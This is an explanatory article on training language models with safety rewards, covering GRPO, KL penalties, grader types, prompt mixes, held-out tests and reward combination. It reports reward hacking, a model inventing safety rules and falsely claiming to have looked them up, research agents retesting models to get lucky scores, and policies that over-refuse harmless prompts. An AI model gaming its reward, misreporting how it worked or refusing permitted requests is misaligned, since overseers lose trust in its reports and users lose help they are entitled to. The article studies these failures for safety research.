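# Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Reward: Designing the Reward and Deciding When to Start

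## What it means to train a language model on a safety reward

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A language model writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, but in this training each attempt is a whole reply, and its score is called the reward. A safety reward scores how safely the model behaved, such as whether it withheld working instructions for a bomb or, if it operates a computer, whether it left alone the files it had no permission to touch. Developers mostly use this training to make a model safer. Some researchers use it to study how unsafe behaviour arises, and others use it to train a second model that searches for unsafe behaviour in the first.

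Before reinforcement learning starts, the model has learned to predict ordinary text and has practised on example answers until it replies to questions instead of continuing them. The practice on examples works token by token, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and the model learns to reproduce text that resembles them. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback on the finished response and learns which responses are better and which to avoid. Nobody has to write the ideal answer, but the training needs a scorer that can tell a better answer from a worse one, which is hard to build for safety.

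### The training loop

Engineers call the language model in training the policy. Each round of training starts with a prompt, such as "How do I kill a Python process that has frozen?", which is harmless despite the word "kill". The policy writes several complete answers, called rollouts. These differ because the policy picks its tokens partly at random, so two might give the command and two might refuse. A grader then scores every rollout. The training algorithm uses the scores to slightly shift the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that well-scored rollouts become more probable and badly scored ones less. The process then repeats with the updated policy and the next prompts. If the model is an agent that runs commands or uses tools, a rollout is its whole sequence of actions.

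*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such run. Its experimental model, R1-Zero, trained on mathematics and programming for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million graded rollouts in total. No team reads that many answers, so the policy learns only from the grader's scores, even where they differ from what the designers mean by good behaviour.

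The rollouts come from the policy itself, so the grader can reward only responses that the policy produces. If the policy never refuses a request for bomb instructions, the grader has no refusals to reward.

### From rewards to advantages

Much recent safety training uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It first appeared in a paper called DeepSeekMath, according to *OR Else* (2026), and it does away with the second network (the "critic") that older methods had to train and store. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

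advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the grader gives 1 to the two answers about the frozen process and 0 to the two refusals. The mean reward is 0.5, and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, gives the command | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
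| 2, gives the command | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 3, refuses | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4, refuses | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Training now makes the first two rollouts more likely and the last two less likely. (Some software divides by one less than the number of rollouts when it computes the standard deviation, which makes the advantages about ±0.87 but doesn't change their signs.) Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so an opening pleasantry gets as much credit as the sentence that answered the question.

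Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Scores of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 yield practically the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0. If a grader scores apologetic answers slightly higher, and nothing else makes the rollouts' scores differ, that small difference can affect training as much as a large one would.

Training compares each rollout only with the others sampled for the same prompt. If four rollouts all contain dangerous detail and score 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the first earns an advantage of about +1.4, and training makes that dangerous answer more likely. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem on harmful prompts and add that a group whose rollouts all score alike gives training no direction.

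### The KL penalty

An algorithm that only maximizes reward can move the policy far from the model that the developers started with. Developers usually limit this with a KL penalty, named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The training code keeps a copy of the starting model as a reference, compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to the same text, and penalizes the policy for the difference. A new behavior persists only if it adds enough reward to offset the penalty. The penalty depends only on the size of the difference, so it discourages improvements as much as equally large changes for the worse.

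How much the penalty restrains the model depends on the settings, which vary widely. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) multiplied the divergence by 0.001 and subtracted the result from the reward. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically stayed below 0.1. When two answers differ by 0.1 on their reward scale, people would pick the higher-scoring one only about 52.5% of the time. They suspected that the penalty might be completely unnecessary.

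DeepSeek-AI also used a KL coefficient of 0.001, but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move any distance from its starting point over a long run. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for models that write out their reasoning, describes GRPO with a fixed reference model.

Chen and colleagues made the penalty much heavier, with a coefficient of 1, and applied it only to harmless prompts. This seems right, because a reference model from before safety training answers many harmful prompts badly, and a penalty on those prompts would hold the policy to the behaviour that the run should remove. When they dropped the penalty and kept the rest of their method, the model's refusals of harmless prompts on a test called XSTest rose from 1.2% to 6.6%. So a KL penalty can have a real effect, but saying only that a run "used a KL penalty"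 tells readers very little.

### Three kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a program. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI had the policy put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and a program compared the contents with the known answer. For programming tasks, software ran the policy's code against test cases. Such checks take little compute and are hard to fool, though not infallible. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes a task of extracting facts from military press releases. In the answer key, 197 of the 4,822 entries spell an Afghan province "paktya" instead of "paktia", so a program that requires an exact match marks the correct spelling wrong.

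A reward model is a neural network that learns to predict human or machine judgements and then scores new text on its own. DeepSeek-AI trained one for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Other teams train theirs on pairs of responses with the better one marked.

The remaining option is a general language model with written instructions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model to answer yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contains an apology or criticises the user.

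Safety work relies on reward models and instructed language models because a safety prompt, unlike an arithmetic problem, rarely has a known correct answer to check a reply against. The right reply to a question about explosives depends on how much detail it gives and what a reader could do with it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compares two prompts that ask for the same technical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge at a distance. OpenAI's model o3 answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the blunter one. A program could detect refusals by searching for "I can't help with that", but it could not decide whether a refusal was right, or whether a reply full of polite caveats contained the one figure that an attacker lacked.

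People find this hard too. When Mu and colleagues had annotators rank replies to messages about self-harm, some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

A program can check some safety requirements, mostly for agents, such as whether a file still exists or whether a password left the machine. A designer who can phrase the requirement that way should do so, but this isn't possible for most conversation. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for mathematics and code because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. It still used one for harmlessness, and in the last stage of training R1 it used rewards of this kind only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

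### Reward hacking

The exploitation that worried DeepSeek-AI is called reward hacking, which means earning high reward without doing what the designer wanted. A policy can learn to do this without scheming, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including any easy shortcut that a flawed grader scores highly.

Early in their project, Bai, Jones and colleagues found that many of their policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This happened because crowdworkers had tried to provoke the model and had marked the more harmful of two replies, which taught the reward model what to avoid but very little about how to reply well to a difficult message. A policy could therefore get an excellent harmlessness score with a stock phrase.

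The same team also tried to observe the effect directly. They split their comparison data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. In the run they describe in most detail, the two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training reward model gave the policy higher scores than the other model did, which suggests that part of the reward now came from quirks of the training model. The gap probably understates the problem because, as the team pointed out, two models trained on the same kind of data can make the same mistakes.

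### How the method developed

The work from 2022 used models far weaker than today's, but its vocabulary and several of its mistakes persist. Bai, Jones and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a harmless assistant from human comparisons. Later that year Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human labels for harm with judgements by a language model that followed a short list of written principles. When over-trained, their policies began telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rule-based rewards, published in 2024, replaced general principles with detailed yes-or-no rules. OpenAI had already been using them since it launched GPT-4, according to its paper *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

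In 2025 Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded output that is both safe and helpful, instead of correct refusal, and used the method in GPT-5. Around the same time researchers began to apply GRPO to the safety of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *SafeGRPO* (2025) did this for models that take images as well as text. In 2026 Chen and colleagues studied where plain GRPO falls short. In their comparison, ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes on example responses, had a much lower average error than plain GRPO on two Qwen3 models (4.5% against 15.5% on the larger one), but plain GRPO did better on two distilled DeepSeek models.

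### Three purposes, and what counts as success

A safety training run succeeds if the model gives fewer harmful responses to prompts it wasn't trained on, still answers harmless requests, and keeps its other abilities. It is easy to achieve one of these without the others. When Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model with plain GRPO, harmful responses on HarmBench, a standard test, fell from 52.3% to 18.8%. But refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 25.6%, and the average reasoning score dropped by more than four points. The same method on the larger Qwen3 model barely raised refusals of harmless prompts (from 0.4% to 2%), but it reduced harmful responses on HarmBench only from 35.1% to 27.7%.

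A training run meant to study how a behaviour arises succeeds if it produces an explanation that holds up when tested, though the model may well end up worse. Chen and colleagues began with such a run, using plain GRPO on harmful prompts with a reward of one for safe responses and zero for unsafe ones. In half of the groups of eight rollouts, every response was unsafe, and on difficult prompts the unsafe responses grew more varied as training went on. This is a poor way to make a model safe, but the run was useful because it suggested a mechanism that the team could then test by adding remedies one at a time.

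Studies of this kind depend on keeping everything else constant. DeepSeek-AI placed few constraints on R1-Zero to "accurately observe the model's natural progression", and reported that the word "wait", a sign of the model rechecking its work, became much more common after step 8,000. But the company also doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, and responses immediately became much longer. The timing alone doesn't show whether the model's reasoning changed spontaneously or because it had more room.

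The third purpose is to train an investigator model, which looks for inputs that make another model behave in some specified way. The reward is reversed, so the investigator scores when its target misbehaves. Its prompts may be vile, which is tolerable because the public never uses it. It succeeds if the failures it finds are reproducible, varied, and could plausibly occur in real use. An investigator that keeps finding the same trick can get a very high reward and still be nearly useless to the people auditing the target.

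## Specifying the behaviour, the prompts and the held-out tests

The goal "be safer" is too vague for a grader to score. One engineer might think it means the model should refuse any question about drugs, and another that it should answer a question about an overdose quickly and accurately. Before choosing a reward, a team has to write down which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond to each kind. It then has to choose the training prompts and the tests that will show whether training worked.

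### The content policy and the behaviour policy

Mu and colleagues used two sets of rules. A content policy defines precisely which requests are unsafe, and a behaviour policy gives the ideal response to each kind. (These are policies in the everyday sense of the word, and have nothing to do with the policy that training adjusts.)

The example content policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It divided each area into categories, at least one of which covered requests that the model should answer. The behaviour policy then gave each category one of three response types. A hard refusal contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal acknowledges the user's emotional state and gently encourages them to seek help, but withholds the harmful information. "Comply" means answering as helpfully as possible.

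| Area | Request | Response type |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal advice | "give me a malware program in C++" | Hard refusal |
| Criminal advice | A historical summary of a crime | Comply |
| Self-harm | "I've been so sad lately, I want to end it all" | Soft refusal |
| Self-harm | "Write a story where the main character commits suicide" | Comply |

The right response depends on more than the topic. Two of these requests concern suicide, but one comes from a person who may be in danger and the other asks for fiction. An instruction to "refuse politely" would also be too vague, because soft and hard refusals have different requirements. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but counts as a mistake in a hard one.

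Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on the policies, and warned that their example covers only a few harms. Their experiments therefore test how well a model can learn a set of rules, not whether those rules are right.

A year later, Yuan and colleagues changed the rule itself. Under OpenAI's earlier rule on wrongdoing, the model refused any prompt that asked for advice or instructions, or looked too much like it did. The new rule depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which they call "meaningful facilitation". Detailed procedures and troubleshooting count as facilitation, but a broad overview of well-known methods doesn't, so the model may describe in general terms how car thieves work. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information. The response types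 changed accordingly to a direct answer, a "safe completion" that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

The newer rule is better for questions that have both innocent and harmful uses, but it makes grading harder because the grader must judge how much a particular answer would help a criminal. Under the 2024 scheme, a team can give every prompt a response type in advance and have people check the labels. The labels need checking because even a perfect grader will reward the wrong kind of response if the prompt is mislabelled. When Mu and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones, people agreed with 85% of the "comply" labels, 90% of the hard refusals and 96% of the soft refusals.

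### Why harmful prompts are not enough

If every training prompt is harmful, a model can earn a very high reward by refusing everything. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports this in early runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too.

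Ordinary requests, such as help with a cover letter, give the model practice at being useful but teach it little about when not to refuse, because it probably wouldn't refuse them anyway. A boundary prompt is more informative because the model may refuse it in some rollouts and answer it in others. For example, Mu and colleagues tested a prompt asking for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, and a model trained on human safety labels refused it.

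Harmful prompts are also most useful when the model sometimes fails on them. Kim and colleagues collected some of theirs by attacking their own starting model to find prompts it handled badly.

They also tested boundary prompts by taking some harmless prompts from a general set of instructions and others from a collection of requests that sound toxic but aren't. Adding the toxic-sounding requests reduced refusals while safety held steady. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports something similar for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. Its triggers are cues that a model has learned to associate with refusing. When the harmless examples for a Llama 2 model came from Alpaca, a general dataset, refusals of harmless requests rose sharply. Harmless examples that contained the triggers kept those refusals much lower, and the model still became safer. Neither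 result comes from reinforcement learning on a large model, but both suggest that a team should choose harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

### How much of each kind

Mu and colleagues used about 6,700 conversations, each ending with a user's request. They trained on 5,871 and kept 880 for testing. The "comply" group contained both boundary requests and ordinary ones.

| Response type | Training (human labels) | Training (automatic labels) | Test (human labels) | Test (automatic labels) |
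|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2,679 | 2,855 | 316 | 375 |
| Hard refusal | 2,679 | 2,537 | 473 | 422 |
| Soft refusal | 513 | 479 | 91 | 83 |
| Total | 5,871 | 5,871 | 880 | 880 |

Hard refusals and "comply" prompts are equal in number according to the human labels. The runs with rule-based rewards used the automatic labels, which gave them 318 more "comply" prompts than hard refusals. The team did not correct this imbalance because they wanted every method to train on the same prompts.

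They then varied the amount and the mix of safety prompts, one at a time, on a medium-sized model. Showing the model more of the safety prompts made it safer and improved the style of its refusals most, but slightly increased over-refusal. Changing the ratio of hard-refusal to "comply" prompts clearly traded safety against over-refusal. The model wrote soft refusals poorly when prompts for them were about a quarter as common as "comply" prompts. Raising them to roughly the same number improved the style of soft refusals without harming the other safety measures. A response type that matters but rarely comes up may need more than its natural share of the prompts.

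Kim and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained on 2,000 prompts and varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. A higher share made the model safer but also made it refuse more often.

Some developers use a much larger share of harmful prompts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which safety tasks made up 5% of all the training data, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. During reinforcement learning, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to the starting model, but answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. A later training stage recovered most of those answers but lost some of the refusals. These figures are consistent with the trade-off, though the ratio may not be the only cause. No ratio is correct for every team, so each team has to choose one according to whether it thinks it is worse to answer a harmful request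 or to refuse a harmless one.

### A worked example

Suppose that a company wants to make a chat model with 8 billion parameters safer. (The company, the model and all the numbers are invented.) It collects 5,000 prompts:

| Kind of prompt | Share | Number | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40% | 2,000 | Hard refusal, or soft refusal for self-harm |
| Boundary | 30% | 1,500 | Comply |
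| Ordinary | 30% | 1,500 | Comply |

The model generates eight rollouts per prompt, so one pass through the prompts produces 40,000 responses to grade. If one in ten prompt labels is wrong, 4,000 of those responses will be rewarded by the wrong standard, so it is worth spending a few days checking the labels by hand.

The mix is a reasonable starting point, though nobody has shown it is the best. If only 100 of the harmful prompts concern self-harm, Mu and colleagues' result suggests adding more.

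### Three uses for tests

The company will probably train several versions of the model, with different rewards or prompt mixes, and compare them on a set of tests called tuning tests. Each time it keeps the version with the best score, it favours versions that suit those particular questions or were lucky, so the winning score is likely to overstate how well the model behaves.

A held-out test is for evaluating the selected model after tuning is finished. If the company changes the reward because of a poor result and reruns the test, the test has become a tuning test, and the company needs a new held-out one. The company also needs capability tests, on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, because safety training can damage abilities that safety tests don't measure.

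Keeping test prompts out of the training data takes some care. Kim and colleagues wanted to compare their model with two published ones, but the training data for both had included XSTest, the over-refusal test they planned to use, so they retrained both without it. They took the boundary prompts for training their own model from a different collection.

Testing on new prompts doesn't help much if the grader makes the same errors it made in training. Mu and colleagues' internal test used unseen prompts but scored the answers with the same rules as the training reward. They recognised that the test and the reward might share errors, so they also had people judge responses without knowing which model had written them. They used public tests too, after removing 52 XSTest prompts that fell outside their content policy, which left 198. A public test reflects its makers' view of what a model should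 answer, so a team should check that it agrees with that view before counting failures.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

The fullest example of such a division comes from Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to invent training methods that would fix faults in small open models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's own models. They worked on ten failures:

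- sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief)
- jailbreaks (answering a harmful request in disguise)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Together they proposed 1,601 methods. The tuning score for each failure came from three to five benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions. Another benchmark was held out in files the agents had no permission to read. For jailbreaks, the agents tuned on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and StrongREJECT was the held-out test.

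The researchers scored each benchmark by how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9, on a test where 1 is perfect, has closed 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third:

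geometric mean = ∛(0.8 × 0.8 × 0) = 0

arithmetic mean = (0.8 + 0.8 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.53

The arithmetic mean ranks this method above one that closes half of the gap on all three. The geometric mean ranks it below, because good results on the other benchmarks can't make up for a lack of improvement on one. This rule becomes too strict when there are many measures and some have little room to improve. When the team later scored ten failures together, it took the geometric mean over only the measures that improved and multiplied it by the fraction of measures that improved.

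Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the method with the best tuning score also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which they acknowledge made it a validation set. So they ran another test that they had not used to make any choices. It used Petri, a tool in which one model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over several turns. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger.

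Using several tuning benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. When the team let agents tune on only one prompt-injection test, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection test and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). The team repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, with eight agents on each of three benchmarks. Every group improved on its own benchmark, but the winners' average change on the tests they hadn't seen was within 0.03 of zero.

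Even with several benchmarks, raising the tuning score eventually brought little further improvement. The untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10 for deception on Petri, where lower is safer. The winning method scored 5.7, no better than the 5.4 of a method from the middle of the ranking. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures and leave open whether the gains flatten, but the result is a good reason not to spend weeks on the last few points of the tuning score.

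The capability check detects only large losses. It used 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics questions and 200 questions on following instructions, and rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any test fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 questions and a score near 70%, the interval extends more than 6 points either way, so a model can lose about 12 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all ten passed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that abilities are unchanged. With 1,000 questions, the same rule would catch a drop of about 6 points. Such tests also don't cover everything worth protecting. In a later run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the submission with the highest safety score failed a separate check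 because it refused too many harmless requests.

The team caught the agents cheating in 39 cases. In 26 of them, the agent had tested the same model again to try for a higher score by chance. People do this too, often without thinking of it as cheating.

The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced human researchers, whose ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method outperformed the humans' ideas on all seven. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate trial, agents running on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released model closed 72%.

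The study did not mainly test reinforcement learning. The agents could use any training method, and 56% of their proposals relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, while 28% relied mainly on learning from pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning was rare because 30 minutes on one GPU leaves little time for it. The study is good evidence about how to arrange tests but much weaker evidence about what a safety reward can achieve. Anthropic also says it didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

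### Writing down what would refute a hypothesis

If a run is meant to explain something, the team should also commit to a prediction beforehand, because people can explain almost any result once they have seen it. Each of Anthropic's agents had to write a short paper before training that described its idea, data and settings. The software froze the text and later published it beside the result. The agents didn't have to say what result would count against their idea, and a human team would do well to include that.

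Suppose the company in the example wants to know whether boundary prompts reduce over-refusal. It plans two runs with the same starting model, graders and 2,000 harmful prompts. Run A adds 3,000 ordinary prompts, and run B adds 1,500 ordinary and 1,500 boundary prompts. Before training, the company writes:

- **Hypothesis:** run B will refuse held-out boundary prompts at least 5 percentage points less often than run A.
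- **Test:** 500 boundary prompts from a source that neither run used.
- **Refuted if:** the whole 95% confidence interval for the reduction lies below 5 points.
- **Supported if:** the whole interval lies above 5 points. Any other result leaves the question open.
- **Condition:** run B must not answer harmful requests more than 2 points more often than run A.

If both models refuse around 8% of the test prompts, the interval extends about 3.3 points either way. A measured reduction of 1 point would then refute the hypothesis, but a reduction of 5 points would be inconclusive. The company can work this out in advance and write more test prompts if it wants a clearer answer. Run B might refuse less simply because it had learned less about safety, which is why the last condition matters.

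The interval accounts only for random variation in the choice of test prompts, but training also varies randomly. Mu and colleagues found that results after reinforcement learning often varied a lot, and averaged five late checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each run. Checkpoints from one run share much of their history, so repeating both runs, along with any control runs, using different random seeds would better show whether the difference is real.

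## Choosing the reward components and combining them

A behaviour policy describes the right response in words, but the training algorithm needs one number for each rollout. Most teams score several properties of a response separately and then combine the scores. Even with sensible components, the reward can rank responses in the wrong order if the team combines the scores badly.

### The usual components

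The safety component measures how much disallowed content a response contains. *ThinkSafe* takes it from a guard model, a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe:

safety = P("safe") ÷ (P("safe") + P("unsafe"))

This gives a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how confident the guard model is, not how bad the response is. Yuan and colleagues score severity instead, giving 1 for full compliance with the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for borderline content. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) checks ten kinds of harm separately and counts a response as safe only if it clears a margin on most of them and does badly on none. Without a safety component, the reward does little to favor a good refusal over a dangerous answer. When Mu and colleagues tried a reward model trained only on helpfulness,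 it did not separate perfect refusals from clumsy ones, or either from disallowed content.

Helpfulness measures what the user gets out of the response, and a reward model or an instructed language model usually grades it. Yuan and colleagues count both direct helpfulness, which means doing what the user asked, and indirect helpfulness, which means explaining a refusal clearly or offering a safe alternative that serves the user's underlying goal. If nothing scores helpfulness, a curt refusal gets the same reward as a thoughtful one. When Mu and colleagues removed the helpfulness score from their safety prompts, over-refusal rose slightly.

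A third component measures only whether the model answered or refused when it should have. The grader needs a label for the prompt and then only has to recognise a refusal, which is fairly easy. In Mu and colleagues' first set of human comparisons, this signal was too weak because only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal that was rated badly. The resulting reward model scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers, and the policy they trained on it refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation.

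Honesty is harder to score because the grader has to know what is true or what the model actually did. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks for one narrow kind of dishonesty. Its model can look up safety rules with a tool, but it sometimes invented rules and pretended to have looked them up. A second language model checks for this, and a response that does it gets a total reward of zero. Without such a check, a model can earn the full safety reward while misleading the user about how it reached its answer.

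A program should check the format. *ThinkSafe* gives 1 point if the response marks off its reasoning with exactly one pair of tags in the right order, and 0 otherwise. If the software can't tell where the reasoning stops and the answer begins, the other graders may score the wrong text. The model also may not be able to follow the format yet. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got the format right in under 5% of tool-calling tests.

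An agent's reward also needs a component for tool-use faults, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or leaving out an argument. A program can count these too, but it can't detect whether a well-formed command deletes the wrong files, so the reward also needs a judge that looks at the consequences of the agent's actions.

### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a user asks the company's model how to get into a neighbour's bank account, and the policy writes four responses. The graders score each one separately for helpfulness and safety (all the scores are invented). The last three columns combine the two scores in different ways.

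| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product | Gate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full unsafe answer | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Partly unsafe answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

The company's policy forbids giving any working detail, so the company wants the refusal with an alternative ranked first, then the bare refusal, then the partly unsafe answer, and the full unsafe answer last. All three methods rank the refusal with an alternative first, but the sum and the product rank the partly unsafe answer above the bare refusal.

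### Weighted sums

The obvious fix for the sum is to give safety more weight:

total reward = helpfulness + w × safety

The bare refusal scores higher than the partly unsafe answer once w exceeds 1.4. With w = 2, the totals, in the order of the table, are 1.0, 2.1, 2.6 and 1.8, which is the ranking the company wants. But a weight that works for one set of scores may fail for another. If the grader had given the partly unsafe answer 0.9 for safety, w would have to exceed 7 for the bare refusal to score higher. A weight that large also magnifies small errors in the safety grader, including on harmless prompts.

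*SAVeR²* (2026), a method for reasoning models, adds weighted scores for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness to its main safety score, and tests several sets of weights. Mu and colleagues computed the weights for their rule-based rewards from examples.

They first broke the behaviour policy into the simple statements, or propositions, behind the grader's yes-or-no questions, such as "refuses" and "provides at least part of what was asked". The method uses the grader's probability of "yes" to each one as a number. It also combines these probabilities into five classes, which range from an ideal response to one with disallowed content. Depending on the response type, this gives 18 to 23 numbers per response, and the total reward adds them to the score of the helpfulness reward model:

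total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × number₁ + w₂ × number₂ + …

To find the weights, the team had a model write four responses to each prompt. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one response containing the disallowed content. The rules say which of any two responses is better, and a fitting program adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

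loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

The loss is zero only when the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. If the ideal refusal scores 2.0 and a judgemental one scores 1.6, the lead is 0.4, so the loss is 0.6. There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough.

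Mu and colleagues compared a model trained only for helpfulness, one that also learned from human safety ratings, and one that used rule-based rewards. The table shows their results in the blind test with human judges. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is high only if both are high.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused | F1 |
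|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards had the best F1 score, but that score makes the helpfulness-only model look better than it is, because only 70 of the 353 test prompts called for a hard refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the helpfulness-only model avoided disallowed content 69.3% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with rule-based rewards and 99.8% for the one trained with human ratings. The human-ratings model was the safest, but it refused about one harmless request in seven. A developer who cared far more about preventing harm than about annoying users might still have chosen it.

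The team also tried setting the weights by hand, with 1 for an ideal response, −1 for disallowed content and evenly spaced values in between. On a medium-sized model, 96.2% of responses then avoided disallowed content, compared with 94.5% with the fitted weights, but the model answered only 90.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 93.7%. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised the first figure to 98.6% and lowered the second to 87.7%. (The paper's appendix seems to have swapped the two column headings, so these figures follow its text.) The style of refusals differed more. With the fitted weights, 76.7% of hard refusals were in the ideal form, compared with 2.9% with the smaller hand-set weights, which were large enough to prevent most dangerous answers but too small to override the helpfulness model's scores on tone.

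Many designs still use points set by hand. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment* gives −1 for an unsafe response, 1.25 for a safe one and 2.5 for one that is safe and friendly. Because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group of responses, the exact points matter only when a group has three or more different scores.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Yuan and colleagues score both components from 0 to 1 and multiply them:

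total reward = helpfulness × safety

A high score on one component can't make up for a zero on the other. When a request is harmful, the policy can therefore get a high reward only by being indirectly helpful, which creates an incentive to find safe alternatives.

To test the method, which they call safe-completion training, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with the older method, which rewards correct refusals, and one with safe completions. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's content policy compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. The automatic graders mostly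 agreed, though the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests.

OpenAI's production models differed in the same direction. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grading model judged that 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. But the two models differ in many other ways. Even in the controlled experiment, the two versions had also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning. The results are good evidence for the whole method, but they don't show that multiplying the reward components works better than adding them.

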